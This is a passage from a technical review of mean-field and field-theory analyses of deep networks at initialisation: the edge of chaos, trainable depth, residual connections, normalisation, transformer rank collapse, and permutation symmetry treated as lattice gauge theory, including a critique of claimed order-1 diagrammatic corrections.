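| Correlation length ξ, in layers | 3.6 | diverges | 9.1 |

The middle column is the critical point for this bias variance, at infinite width. (Experiments with finite networks put it somewhat lower.) Even there the correlation eventually reaches 1, but slowly. The linear term no longer shrinks the distance, and the next term in the expansion of the map gives

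1 − c_ℓ = (1 − c_{ℓ−1}) − 0.16 (1 − c_{ℓ−1})²,

from which 1 − c_ℓ falls off as about 6/ℓ. Over a hundred layers such a network loses most of the difference between two inputs, but a network with ξ = 3.6 would reduce it by a factor of 10¹².

### Trainable depth: the experiments of 2016

The idea that computation works best between order and chaos is much older than these formulas. Grosvenor and Jefferson trace it at least to a paper by Langton. The two 2016 papers made it quantitative for deep networks.

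Poole and colleagues studied expressivity, the range of functions that a network can compute. They fed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks and followed its image from layer to layer. In the ordered phase, the circle contracted towards a point. In the chaotic phase, it became longer and more tangled, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They proved that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. They also found that the variance settles in about four layers, while correlations take about 20.

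Tangled functions are not necessarily easy to learn, and Schoenholz and colleagues looked at training. A network learns by gradient descent: the computer works out the gradient, which is the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight, and changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It calculates the gradient from the last layer backwards. Each step back multiplies by weights and by φ′, and the average over the weights gives the factor χ₁ again, so the mean squared gradient is

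G_{ℓ−1} = χ₁ G_ℓ.

The gradient vanishes towards the early layers in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase. For the values in the table, the mean squared gradient changes over 240 layers by a factor of about 10⁻²⁹ at σ_w² = 1 and 10²⁰ at σ_w² = 3. The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. To test the derivation, Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons. The gradients vanished or exploded exponentially, at close to the predicted rates except near the transition.

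Their main hypothesis was that training requires information about the inputs to reach the output, so the depth cannot be much greater than ξ. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_b² = 0.05 and σ_w² between 1 and 4, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ. By this rule, the limit is about 22 layers at σ_w² = 1 and 54 at σ_w² = 3, with no limit at the critical point. The pattern was the same for both datasets, two training algorithms, and training runs of different lengths.

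Schoenholz and colleagues read the factor of 6 off their plots, and the theory does not explain it. At that depth the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The experiments also measured only whether a network could fit its training data. The networks that fit it reached 100 per cent accuracy on that data, but 98 per cent on new MNIST images and 55 per cent on new CIFAR-10 images, so being trainable does not guarantee that a network will do well on new data.

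A further test used dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Two copies of one input then pass through different sets of neurons and produce different responses, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ stays finite for every choice of variances. Gradients can still keep their size, but switching off just one per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, in agreement with ξ. This is the best evidence in the paper that correlations between inputs matter separately from the size of the gradients.

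### The edge of chaos is not enough

Bukva and colleagues found that the infinitely many points on the critical line differ, although the 2016 theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. When the variances are small, tanh is nearly linear, and a network of linear layers can compute only linear functions. When they are large, most neurons saturate, with activations close to −1 or 1, where φ′ is nearly zero and gradients are tiny.

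They looked for the middle ground where the activations are spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. As a measure they used the relative entropy between the uniform distribution and the distribution of tanh h, for Gaussian h with variance Δ:

S = ½ ln(8πΔ) + π²/(24Δ) − 2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. The recursion then says which networks settle at this variance:

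σ_b² = 0.82 − 0.36 σ_w².

This line of uniformity crosses the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104. The point (1.76, 0.05) lies on the less saturated side, as did the critical networks in the 2016 experiments.

Bukva and colleagues trained networks of 100 layers with 784 neurons each on MNIST, at many points along the edge of chaos. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At learning rates near 10⁻³, accuracy was about the same up to σ_w² ≈ 2.5 and then dropped. At lower rates, the drop came at larger σ_w², up to ten times the crossing point. On CIFAR-10, the decline was much more gradual. Away from the edge of chaos, networks of 300 layers trained poorly everywhere, and uniformity made no difference.

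In very small networks, with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, saturation affected accuracy independently of criticality. Accuracy stayed level up to a threshold in σ_w² and then fell. The threshold was about twice the predicted value, which is not surprising because the prediction assumes infinite width.

Bukva and colleagues conclude that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. Their tanh results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but they compared accuracy after 30 or 100 passes through the data. They accept that the differences might disappear with unlimited training, so saturation may affect only the speed of learning. With Swish, an activation function that does not saturate for large positive inputs, they found no comparable loss of accuracy along the critical line. They also repeated the depth experiment at the critical point (1.76, 0.05),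 where training worked well up to about 270 layers and then deteriorated, a limit that the infinite-width theory does not predict.

### What residual connections and normalisation changed

Modern networks rarely depend on a careful choice of σ_w² and σ_b². Most have residual (or skip) connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Most also normalise their signals by rescaling them to a standard size.

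Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, repeated the calculation with residual connections. For tanh, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, so a network of ordinary depth stays near the edge of chaos for a wide range of variances. Gradients cannot vanish, and they grow roughly exponentially in the square root of the depth instead of in the depth itself. The theory also predicted which initialisations would give the best MNIST test accuracy: for tanh, those with the least gradient explosion, and for ReLU, those that moved different inputs furthest apart. The best variances depend on the depth, so common initialisation schemes that ignore depth cannot be optimal for these networks.

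Batch normalisation rescales each neuron by its mean and variance over a batch of training examples. According to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), this causes gradients to explode exponentially with depth, whatever the weight variance or activation function. Very deep networks with batch normalisation therefore need residual connections.

A combination that works is the one in Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*. They use layer normalisation, which rescales the pre-activations of a layer to mean zero and variance 1 for each input separately, and add a residual connection of strength μ. The recursion and the slope become

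Δ_{ℓ+1} = B + μ²Δ_ℓ,  χ_ℓ = A/Δ_ℓ + μ²,

with A = σ_w² E[φ′(Z)²] and B = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(Z)²]. The averages are over a standard normal Z at every layer, because of the normalisation.

If μ is less than 1, the variance settles at B/(1 − μ²), and the slope is (1 − μ²)A/B + μ². A and B both grow with σ_w², so their ratio changes little. For tanh with σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.05, layer normalisation without a residual connection raises the slope from 0.76 to 1.05, which lengthens the depth scale of the gradients from 3.6 layers to about 23.

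If μ = 1, the variance grows by B at each layer without settling, so Δ_ℓ is about Bℓ and the slope is 1 + A/(Bℓ). The product of these slopes over L layers grows only as L^{A/B}. With σ_b² = 0.05, the exponent for tanh is 1.05 at σ_w² = 1, 1.10 at σ_w² = 1.76 and 1.13 at σ_w² = 3. The three networks that behaved so differently in the earlier table now behave almost identically. Doshi and colleagues describe the network as critical for any initialisation in this sense.

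They tested this on networks of 50 layers with 500 neurons each, which trained at every combination of variances they tried. They also trained a 100-block version of MLP-Mixer, an image-recognition network built from fully connected layers. It trained well from various starting points with μ = 1, but only close to the critical line with μ = 0.5.

Architectural components such as residual connections and batch normalisation thus came to do much of what initialisation did in the 2016 theory. The older method still works without these components. In 2017, researchers at Google Research used the same kind of theory to choose the initial weights of plain convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. They trained networks with 1,500 layers or more without residual connections or batch normalisation.

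Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, analysed more than 80 models and report that successful networks moved towards criticality over a decade of progress, although no one intended this. One possible reason is the spread of residual connections together with normalisation.

Greg Yang later used the method of following Gaussian pre-activations through the layers in Tensor Programs, a set of theorems about infinitely wide networks. A forum post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, describes the 2016 papers as forerunners of these theorems. The theorems led to μP, a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a narrow network also suit a wide one. The post calls μP perhaps the clearest practical application of deep learning theory.

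Transformers required a new calculation because their attention layers mix the tokens (words or word fragments) of a text. The calculation tracks the correlation between tokens in one sequence instead of between two separate inputs. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, did this calculation for very long sequences by treating the attention weights as the probabilities in a random energy model, a simple model of a disordered magnet.

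An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average over all T tokens, with weights proportional to the exponentials of random scores. Giorlandino and Goldt give these scores a standard deviation of β√(ln T) for tokens of unit size. Below a critical β, equal to √2 for uncorrelated tokens, the weights are nearly uniform, so every token receives nearly the same average and the tokens become alike. This failure, called rank collapse, is the counterpart of the ordered phase. Above the critical β, each token attends to only a few others, chosen at random, and this entropy collapse makes training unstable.

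A strong enough residual connection prevents rank collapse at small β, and the theory gives the minimum strength for each depth. Giorlandino and Goldt tested two initialisations from each regime in a 60-layer version of BERT, an early transformer language model. As predicted, the networks in both collapsed regimes failed to train. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) calls avoiding rank collapse a prerequisite for a deep stack of attention layers to learn meaningful features, but the calculation covers only the forward pass of an untrained network.

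## What does the permutation symmetry of each layer add?

The neurons of a hidden layer have no natural order. One can relabel them independently in each layer without changing what the network computes. Physicists call a symmetry that can be applied independently at each site a gauge symmetry. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan used this symmetry to rewrite the hidden-layer theory as a lattice gauge theory.

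### Relabelling three neurons

In a small example, a hidden layer of three ReLU neurons feeds one output with weights (4, 1, −2). If an input produces the pre-activations (0.5, −1, 2), ReLU gives the activations (0.5, 0, 2), and the output is 2 + 0 − 4 = −2. Listing the third neuron first reorders the pre-activations to (2, 0.5, −1) and the output weights to (−2, 4, 1), but the output is still −4 + 2 + 0 = −2.

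In matrix form, the new order is Ph, where P has the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP is the identity and one can insert it anywhere in the layer equation:

h_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} P_ℓᵀP_ℓ φ(h_ℓ) + b_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} P_ℓᵀ φ(P_ℓh_ℓ) + b_{ℓ+1}.

The second step works because φ acts on each neuron separately, so it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it. Repeating this at every layer gives the full transformation:

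h_ℓ → P_ℓh_ℓ,  b_ℓ → P_ℓb_ℓ,  W_ℓ → P_ℓW_ℓP_{ℓ−1}ᵀ.

Relabelling the neurons in layer ℓ permutes the rows of W_ℓ, and relabelling those in the layer below permutes its columns. Only the input and output have a fixed order. A layer of three neurons has 6 possible orders and a layer of 1,000 has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷, so every wide network has an enormous number of equivalent copies with different weight matrices.

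### Which transformations pass through an activation function

Reordering neurons is one case of a more general symmetry. Multiplying a layer's pre-activations h by a matrix A is equivalent to multiplying its activations by a matrix B if φ(Ah) = Bφ(h) for every h, where φ is the activation function. The next layer's weights can then absorb the inverse of B, so the network's output doesn't change. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out these matrices for several activation functions. For tanh, *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) includes sign changes as well as reorderings.

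| Activation function | Matrices that pass through it |
|---|---|
| identity (linear network) | all invertible matrices |
| ReLU | reorderings combined with positive rescalings |
| sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−h}) | reorderings only |
| tanh | reorderings combined with sign changes |

Because tanh(−h) = −tanh h, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and of all weights into and out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Three tanh neurons therefore have 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent arrangements, from 6 orderings and 8 choices of sign. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan's main example is tanh, but their gauge group contains only the 6 reorderings.

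A general rotation does not commute with tanh. Rotating the pair h = (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which tanh maps to (0.89, 0). Applying tanh first gives (0.76, −0.76), which the rotation maps to (1.08, 0). No fixed matrix B can correct such differences for every h.

A linear network has no φ, so changing the basis of a hidden layer by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged. The ensemble has less symmetry, because the probability density of the Gaussian weights depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotations and reflections preserve but stretching does not. This symmetry is continuous, and Jefferson and Ramakrishnan point out that one could return to continuous depth. Their preliminary calculations for this case produced the "rainbow" diagrams familiar from the theory of large random matrices.

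Godfrey and colleagues also tested the symmetry on trained networks. They trained a small convolutional network with ReLU on CIFAR-10, applied a matrix to the weights and biases of one layer, froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did, as the table predicts.

In a second experiment they joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, with only a reordering and rescaling in between. For most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly better. Two separately trained networks are therefore not simply relabelled copies of each other. Weight matrices related by the symmetry give the same function, but networks trained from different random starts need not compute the same function.

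### Sites, links and plaquettes

Kenneth Wilson introduced lattice gauge theory in 1974 to study the strong nuclear force. The theory represents space and time as a grid of points, called sites. Each site holds a field ψ with several components, which for quarks are the three "colours". The theory allows a separate choice of axes for the components at every site. The difference ψ_n − ψ_{n−1} therefore has no meaning by itself, because the components of its two terms refer to different axes.

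A matrix U_n on the link between the two sites solves this problem by translating from the axes at site n−1 to those at site n. If the axes change by G_n at each site n, the link matrix changes as U_n → G_nU_nG_{n−1}⁻¹. The combination ψ_n − U_nψ_{n−1} then changes only by G_n, as ψ_n does. Physicists call such a combination covariant, and this one is the lattice version of the covariant derivative.

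The link matrices are the gauge field, and in most theories they have their own action. This action depends on the product of the four link matrices around each plaquette, the smallest square of the grid. If the product is not the identity, a field carried around the square comes back changed, and the size of the change measures the field strength. In electromagnetism, the field strength corresponds to the electric and magnetic fields.

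A gauge field on an open one-dimensional lattice, or chain, has no physical content. The chain has no squares, and a path can return to a site only by retracing its links, with each step back undoing a step forward. We can also choose the axes at each site so that every U_n becomes the identity.

### The network as a chain

The rule for the weights, W_ℓ → P_ℓW_ℓP_{ℓ−1}ᵀ, is the same as the rule for a link matrix, because the inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose. This is the basis of the dictionary in Jefferson and Ramakrishnan:

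| Neural network | Lattice gauge theory |
|---|---|
| layer ℓ | site |
| pre-activations h_ℓ | matter field with N components |
| weight matrix W_ℓ | gauge field on the link from ℓ − 1 to ℓ |
| relabelling P_ℓ | gauge transformation at site ℓ |
| h_ℓ − W_ℓh_{ℓ−1}, divided by a | covariant derivative |
| σ_w² | 't Hooft coupling |
| no counterpart | plaquettes and field strength |

The theory stays on the lattice because the permutations form a discrete group. No continuous path connects one relabelling to another, so the usual continuum definition of a gauge field does not apply.

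Because the lattice has no plaquettes, no equation of motion governs the weights, which fits a network whose weights are drawn independently at random. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan expect training to change this. Training time would add a second dimension to the lattice, which would make plaquettes possible, and the weights would evolve.

The dictionary matches weight matrices to link matrices only loosely. A link matrix in a gauge theory belongs to the symmetry group, but a Gaussian random weight matrix is not a permutation. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan call this a minor technical difference, since relabelling turns one Gaussian matrix into another. But it means that no relabelling can turn the weight matrices, which determine what the network computes, into the identity. It also means that going along a link and back gives WᵀW, which is not the identity. The trace of WᵀW is the sum of the squared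 weights, which is invariant under relabelling and appears in the exponent of the Gaussian distribution from which the weights are drawn. In an ordinary gauge theory the corresponding term would be a constant. The weights therefore have their own term in the action, although it is not a field strength.

The idea of treating weights as a gauge field is older. Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, applied it to neural ODEs, which are networks with continuous depth t. In the linear case the equation is

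dx/dt = w(t)x + b(t).

If one replaces x by G(t)x, with G equal to the identity at both ends, the input and output stay the same and the weights change as

w → G⁻¹wG − G⁻¹ dG/dt.

The gauge field of the strong force transforms in the same way. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved a more general result. For any neural ODE, the small changes that preserve its input-output relation correspond one to one with smooth distortions of the space of data and depth that keep the boundary fixed and never reverse the direction of depth.

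In their linear equation, the covariant derivative dx/dt − wx equals b. This derivative contains the entire action of the weights, so the equation has no separate weight term. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan's construction differs on this point.

### How the covariant difference changes the network

Jefferson and Ramakrishnan start from the continuous equation of the 2021 theory without its noise and decay terms, dh/dℓ = Wφ(h) + b. With layers a distance a apart it becomes

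h_ℓ − h_{ℓ−1} = a[W_ℓφ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ].

Relabelling multiplies h_ℓ by P_ℓ but h_{ℓ−1} by P_{ℓ−1}, so the left side is not covariant. They therefore insert the weight matrix as the link:

h_ℓ − W_ℓh_{ℓ−1} = a[W_ℓφ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ].

Every term now changes by P_ℓ. From here the response-field method works as it did before. With z for the response field, the exponent after averaging over weights and biases is

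Σ_ℓ Σ_i { z^i_ℓh^i_ℓ + ½(z^i_ℓ)² [a²σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j (h^j_{ℓ−1} + aφ(h^j_{ℓ−1}))²] }.

Only sums over all neurons of a layer appear, so relabelling leaves the exponent unchanged. At tree level the layer variance follows

Δ_ℓ = a²σ_b² + σ_w²⟨(h_{ℓ−1} + aφ(h_{ℓ−1}))²⟩.

The same derivation for the plain network gave φ(h) in place of h + aφ(h). To see why, move W_ℓh_{ℓ−1} to the other side of the covariant equation:

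h_ℓ = W_ℓ[h_{ℓ−1} + aφ(h_{ℓ−1})] + ab_ℓ.

This is a plain network with the effective activation function h + aφ(h). When φ is tanh, which is bounded by 1, the effective activation grows without bound.

The symmetry did not require this change. Relabel every layer of the plain equation h_ℓ = W_ℓφ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ, and the right side becomes

P_ℓW_ℓP_{ℓ−1}ᵀ φ(P_{ℓ−1}h_{ℓ−1}) + P_ℓb_ℓ = P_ℓ[W_ℓφ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ],

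which is P_ℓh_ℓ. The plain equation is already covariant, and so is the action derived from it earlier. The same holds for any function that acts on each neuron separately, so permutation symmetry cannot decide between φ(h) and h + aφ(h). The extra term comes from the decision to begin with a difference between neighbouring layers.

Its effect on the variance is large. Expanding the square gives

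Δ_ℓ = a²σ_b² + σ_w²[Δ_{ℓ−1} + 2a⟨hφ(h)⟩ + a²⟨φ(h)²⟩],

with h taken from layer ℓ − 1. For tanh and positive a, both averages on the right are positive, so the unlimited growth already noted at σ_w² = 1.76 sets in as soon as σ_w² reaches 1. In the plain tanh network the variance can never exceed σ_w² + σ_b².

The residual network is a useful third case. It obeys the equation that Jefferson and Ramakrishnan started from, before they inserted W_ℓ, and its variance rises by a²(σ_b² + σ_w²⟨φ(h)²⟩) per layer. Numerical integration for tanh with a = 1, σ_b² = 0.05 and a first-layer variance of 0.10 gives these variances at layer 10:

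| | σ_w² = 0.5 | σ_w² = 1 | σ_w² = 1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Residual network | 1.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Covariant difference | 2.5 | 43 | about 1,100 |

As depth increases, the variance stays constant in the plain network and grows roughly in proportion to depth in the residual network. With the covariant difference, the variance settles at 3.3 for σ_w² = 0.5, grows as the square of the depth for σ_w² = 1, and grows exponentially for σ_w² = 1.76.

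A smaller lattice spacing does not cure the growth. As a goes to zero the equation becomes h_ℓ = W_ℓh_{ℓ−1}, a product of random matrices, and at σ_w² = 1.76 the variance still rises from 0.10 to 16 over the same ten layers. The plain network appears at the opposite end. Write the equation as

h_ℓ = (aW_ℓ)[φ(h_{ℓ−1}) + h_{ℓ−1}/a] + ab_ℓ,

and let a go to infinity while aσ_w and aσ_b stay fixed. The unwanted term then disappears. In this theory, a large lattice spacing describes an ordinary network better than a small one.

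The transition between order and chaos also moves. Without biases, the plain tanh network becomes chaotic at σ_w² = 1. The function h + a tanh h has slope 1 + a at the origin, so the covariant version becomes chaotic at σ_w² = 1/(1 + a)², which is 0.25 for a = 1.

To draw Feynman diagrams, Jefferson and Ramakrishnan expand tanh in powers of h, a series that converges only for |h| below π/2. They justify the expansion using a network of 100 layers near σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05. They give the standard deviation of its pre-activations as about π/4, so only about 5 per cent fall outside the range. The π/4 estimate fits the plain network, which has a variance of 0.57 and so a standard deviation of 0.75. But in the network that their equation describes, with a = 1 and the same start as in the table, the standard deviation is already 1.9 at the third layer, which is larger than π/2.

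Even in the plain network, the expansion is only formal. A Gaussian variable always has some probability of lying beyond π/2, and after averaging, the power series for the variance diverges for every positive Δ. The unexpanded average ⟨(h + aφ(h))²⟩ avoids this problem, and the table uses it. (The loop corrections to the variance, which rely on the expanded vertices, are the subject of the next section.)

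Jefferson and Ramakrishnan leave open whether their equation faithfully describes a network away from the continuum limit or instead describes a modified network with a connection like the residual connections in ResNet. They plan to examine this numerically in a companion paper. The algebra already shows that the equation describes a modified network at any finite a, but this network only partly resembles ResNet. A residual connection passes h_{ℓ−1} on unchanged, so neuron i in one layer stays correlated with neuron i in the next. In the modified network, h_{ℓ−1} first goes through the random matrix W_ℓ, which removes that correlation.

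In a residual network, adding h_{ℓ−1} to layer ℓ makes sense only if both layers list their neurons in the same order. Godfrey and colleagues therefore require a common transformation for all layers joined by residual connections. Because one relabelling must apply to the whole chain, the network has a global symmetry instead of a gauge symmetry, which would allow a separate relabelling for each layer.

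### Does the symmetry remove correlations between layers?

Jefferson and Ramakrishnan attribute the zero correlation between neurons in different layers to gauge invariance. They argue that only quantities unchanged by relabelling the neurons within each layer can be observables, such as h_ℓᵀh_ℓ and (h_ℓᵀh_ℓ)(h_mᵀh_m). This argument would be sound in a theory of quarks, because no combination of the three colours of a single quark stays the same under every gauge transformation.

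Permutations are a weaker constraint, since they also leave the sum S_ℓ = Σ_i h^i_ℓ and the product S_ℓS_m unchanged.

As noted earlier, the zero depends on weights with mean zero, and an example shows how large the correlation can otherwise be. Give every weight between layers 1 and 2 a mean of μ/N and keep the variance at σ_w²/N. All weights still have the same distribution, so the ensemble has the same permutation symmetry as before. Let φ(h) = h, leave out the biases, and let the neurons of layer 1 be independent with variance 1. Then S_2 equals μS_1 plus a random part with variance σ_w²N, while S_1 has variance N. The correlation coefficient of the two sums is

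μ/√(μ² + σ_w²),

or 0.71 for μ = σ_w = 1, at every width. The shift in each weight is hard to notice: at N = 1000 the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.032.

For tanh, one could repair the gauge argument by enlarging the group to include the sign changes in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*. These turn S_ℓ into a different sum, so S_ℓ is no longer invariant. But the ensemble has this larger symmetry only when the weights and biases are distributed symmetrically about zero, so the argument still needs an assumption about the weights.

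Invariant quantities that contain the weights can also link two layers. An example is h_ℓᵀW_ℓφ(h_{ℓ−1}), the counterpart of gauge-theory invariants that join fields at different sites by the links between them. Relabelling the neurons does not change it, and its average in the plain network is N(Δ_ℓ − σ_b²), or 0.52 per neuron at σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05 once the variance has settled. It measures the part of the signal in layer ℓ that came through the weights. One has to calculate it before averaging over the weights, because afterwards the action no longer contains them.

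### Symmetries of the function and of its distribution

Relabelling neurons changes the description of a network and leaves its function alone, so the symmetry cannot help a signal to travel through the layers. A different kind of symmetry can. Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, built networks with complex-valued neurons and the activation function

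φ(z) = z tanh(|z|)/|z|,

which shrinks the magnitude of z and keeps its phase. Turning all the phases of the first internal layer by the same angle then turns those of every later layer by that angle, with no change in the weights.

When the weight variance is small, the signal dies out and the angle has no effect. Above a transition at σ_w = 1, the signal survives and the angle passes through any number of layers. The relative phase between two inputs also stays exactly constant at infinite width, although the strength of their correlation slowly decays. Iqbal and colleagues compare this to Goldstone modes, the long-lived waves that appear when a physical system settles into a state that breaks a continuous symmetry.

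They trained such networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The networks had 100 layers and no residual connections or normalisation. Accuracy after five epochs (passes through the data) began to rise at the transition, while networks with the same activation function but unrestricted weights trained poorly. Permutations have no counterpart to this angle, because they are discrete and require changing the weights along with the neurons.

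Another group of symmetries holds for the ensemble of networks but not for individual networks. Maiti, Stoner and Halverson (2021), in *Symmetry-via-Duality*, looked for transformations of the output function f that leave its probability distribution unchanged. They calculated the averages of products of outputs as integrals over the weights and checked whether a transformation changed these averages.

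A network with D outputs computes f(x) = Wg(x) + b, where g(x) is the last hidden layer after activation. Rotating the outputs by R gives RWg(x) + Rb. If W and b are Gaussian with mean zero, RW and Rb have the same distributions as W and b, so the rotated function is as probable as the original. The ensemble is therefore symmetric under all rotations of its outputs, at every width. The same argument applies to rotations of the input, which act on the first weight matrix.

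This applies to hidden layers too. A single layer's pre-activations are also a weight matrix times the previous layer's activations, plus a bias, so their distribution is symmetric under all rotations, even for tanh. The symmetry shrinks to permutations only when one considers successive layers together, because the variance of layer ℓ + 1 depends on Σ_i φ(h^i_ℓ)², which rotations change. Permutations are therefore only part of the symmetry of any one layer in a random network. Unlike rotation symmetry, though, permutation symmetry holds for each individual network and survives training. Training usually destroys the ensemble's rotation symmetry because ordinary class labels single out particular directions among the outputs.

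Maiti and colleagues tested whether networks reach higher accuracy when their initial weight distribution is symmetric. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons and ten outputs on Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs. The labels were one-hot, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. The initial weights of k of the ten outputs had mean μ instead of zero, which reduced the rotation symmetry to the other 10 − k outputs. They tried five values of k from 0 to 10 and values of μ from 0 to 0.2, with 20 runs for each combination. Test accuracy was highest with the full symmetry and fell significantly as k and μ increased.

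They then reversed the labels, so that the correct class had a 0 and the other nine had a 1, and gave all ten outputs the mean μ. Accuracy rose with μ up to about 0.02 to 0.04, then fell. In this same range, the average output before training, which was between 25μ and 50μ, was close to 1, the value of nine of the ten labels. Maiti and colleagues conclude that breaking the symmetry helps only when it moves the outputs towards the labels.

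A simpler explanation that fits both results is that training must first correct a large error, because at μ = 0.2 the average output starts between 5 and 10, while the labels are 0 and 1. The experiments changed both the symmetry and the initial distance from the labels. A further experiment could separate these effects by raising the variance of the output weights while keeping their mean at zero, which makes the starting outputs just as large without breaking the rotation symmetry.

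## Do fluctuations between networks change the average variance at infinite width?

The mean-field equation gives the variance of each layer at infinite width. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) and Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026) claim that an infinite family of Feynman diagrams changes the propagator by an amount of order 1, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. One would expect corrections to shrink as 1/N. If they are right, the usual formulas for layer variance and correlation length are wrong even for infinitely wide networks.

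An exact calculation of the variance in a linear network contradicts the claim that fluctuations between networks change the average variance at infinite width. The diagrams do contribute, but the mean-field equation already includes their sum, and both papers add it a second time.

### The Feynman rules of the 2026 theory

In Jefferson and Ramakrishnan's network, all neurons of layer ℓ share the variance a²σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})², where ψ(h) = h + aφ(h) is the effective activation function. They turn the sum into a field of its own,

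M_ℓ = √(σ_w²/N) Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})²,

and enforce this definition with a partner variable M̃_ℓ, as the response field z enforces the layer equation. (They write 𝔄 and A for these two fields.) The exponent becomes

Σ_ℓ { M̃_ℓM_ℓ + Σ_i [ z^i_ℓh^i_ℓ + ½a²σ_b²(z^i_ℓ)² ] } + √(σ_w²/N) Σ_ℓ Σ_i { ½M_ℓ(z^i_ℓ)² − M̃_ℓψ(h^i_{ℓ−1})² }.

The first sum is the free part and the second the interaction.

M_ℓ has a non-zero mean, m_ℓ = √(σ_w²/N) ⟨Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})²⟩. Perturbation theory works best with fields that fluctuate around zero, so Jefferson and Ramakrishnan replace M_ℓ by M_ℓ + m_ℓ, where the new M_ℓ is meant to be only the deviation from the mean. The mean itself moves into the free part, where it joins the bias term and gives the tree-level variance

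Δ_ℓ = a²σ_b² + √(σ_w²/N) m_ℓ.

To read off the vertices, they expand ψ(h)² = Σ_n γ_n hⁿ, with n even. For tanh, γ_2 = (1 + a)² and γ_4 = −2a(1 + a)/3. The rules are then:

| Element of a diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| Line from h to h, same neuron and layer | Δ_ℓ |
| Line from h to z, same neuron and layer | −1 |
| Line from M to M̃, same layer | −1 |
| Vertex joining M_ℓ to two z's of layer ℓ | ½√(σ_w²/N) |
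| Vertex joining M̃_ℓ to n h's of layer ℓ − 1 | −γ_n√(σ_w²/N) |
| Sum over a free neuron index in a loop | N |

The last vertex is the only element that connects two layers.

Under these rules, the two vertices at the ends of each M–M̃ line together contribute a factor of 1/N, and each loop with its own neuron index contributes a factor of N. A diagram with as many such loops as M–M̃ lines is therefore of order 1.

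### Cactus diagrams and the corrected propagator

The simplest diagram of this kind describes a neuron in layer ℓ. Its line meets an M–M̃ line, the stem, and at the other end of the stem sits a closed loop for a neuron of layer ℓ − 1. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan give its value as

(γ_2/2) a²σ_w² Δ_{ℓ−1}.

Another stem can connect this loop to a loop from layer ℓ − 2, and so on down to the input. A vertex with four or more h's can also hold several loops, each with stems of its own. Physicists call these cactus diagrams and know them from the O(N) vector model. All of them are of order 1.

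To add them all up, Jefferson and Ramakrishnan write X_ℓ for the corrected variance and derive the recursion

X_ℓ = Δ_ℓ + (a²σ_w²/2) Σ_{k≥1} [γ_{2k}/(2k)!] (2Δ_{ℓ−1})^k Σ_{n=0}^{k} (k − n)! (X_{ℓ−1}/2Δ_{ℓ−1})ⁿ,

with X_0 = Δ_0. Here k is the number of petals on the lowest stem, and n is the number of those petals that contain the corrected propagator of the layer below. Cutting the sum off at some k does not limit the number of loops, because even the k = 1 term contains towers that reach all the way down to the input.

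Jefferson and Ramakrishnan also prove that the sum over k converges. For tanh, the coefficients γ_{2k} shrink roughly as (4/π²)^k. The factorials in the inner sum are at most k!, while the prefactor has (2k)! in its denominator, and k!/(2k)! falls roughly as (e/4k)^k. They check three cases: n much smaller than k, n a fixed fraction of k, and n equal to k. In each case, a power such as k^k in the denominator eventually outgrows everything else. They find no closed formula for the sum, but they rewrite it with the Riemann zeta function, which replaces the sum over petals by a sum over the terms kept in each vertex.

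Both papers interpret the order-1 correction as what Grosvenor and Jefferson call "fluctuations from typicality" in the ensemble. Finite width produces separate, smaller corrections. Both papers compare σ_w² to a temperature. At σ_w = 0 the weights are no longer random, and the correction disappears. They expect the distribution to remain Gaussian at infinite width, with only its variance changed, but do not prove this.

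### A layer whose variance is known

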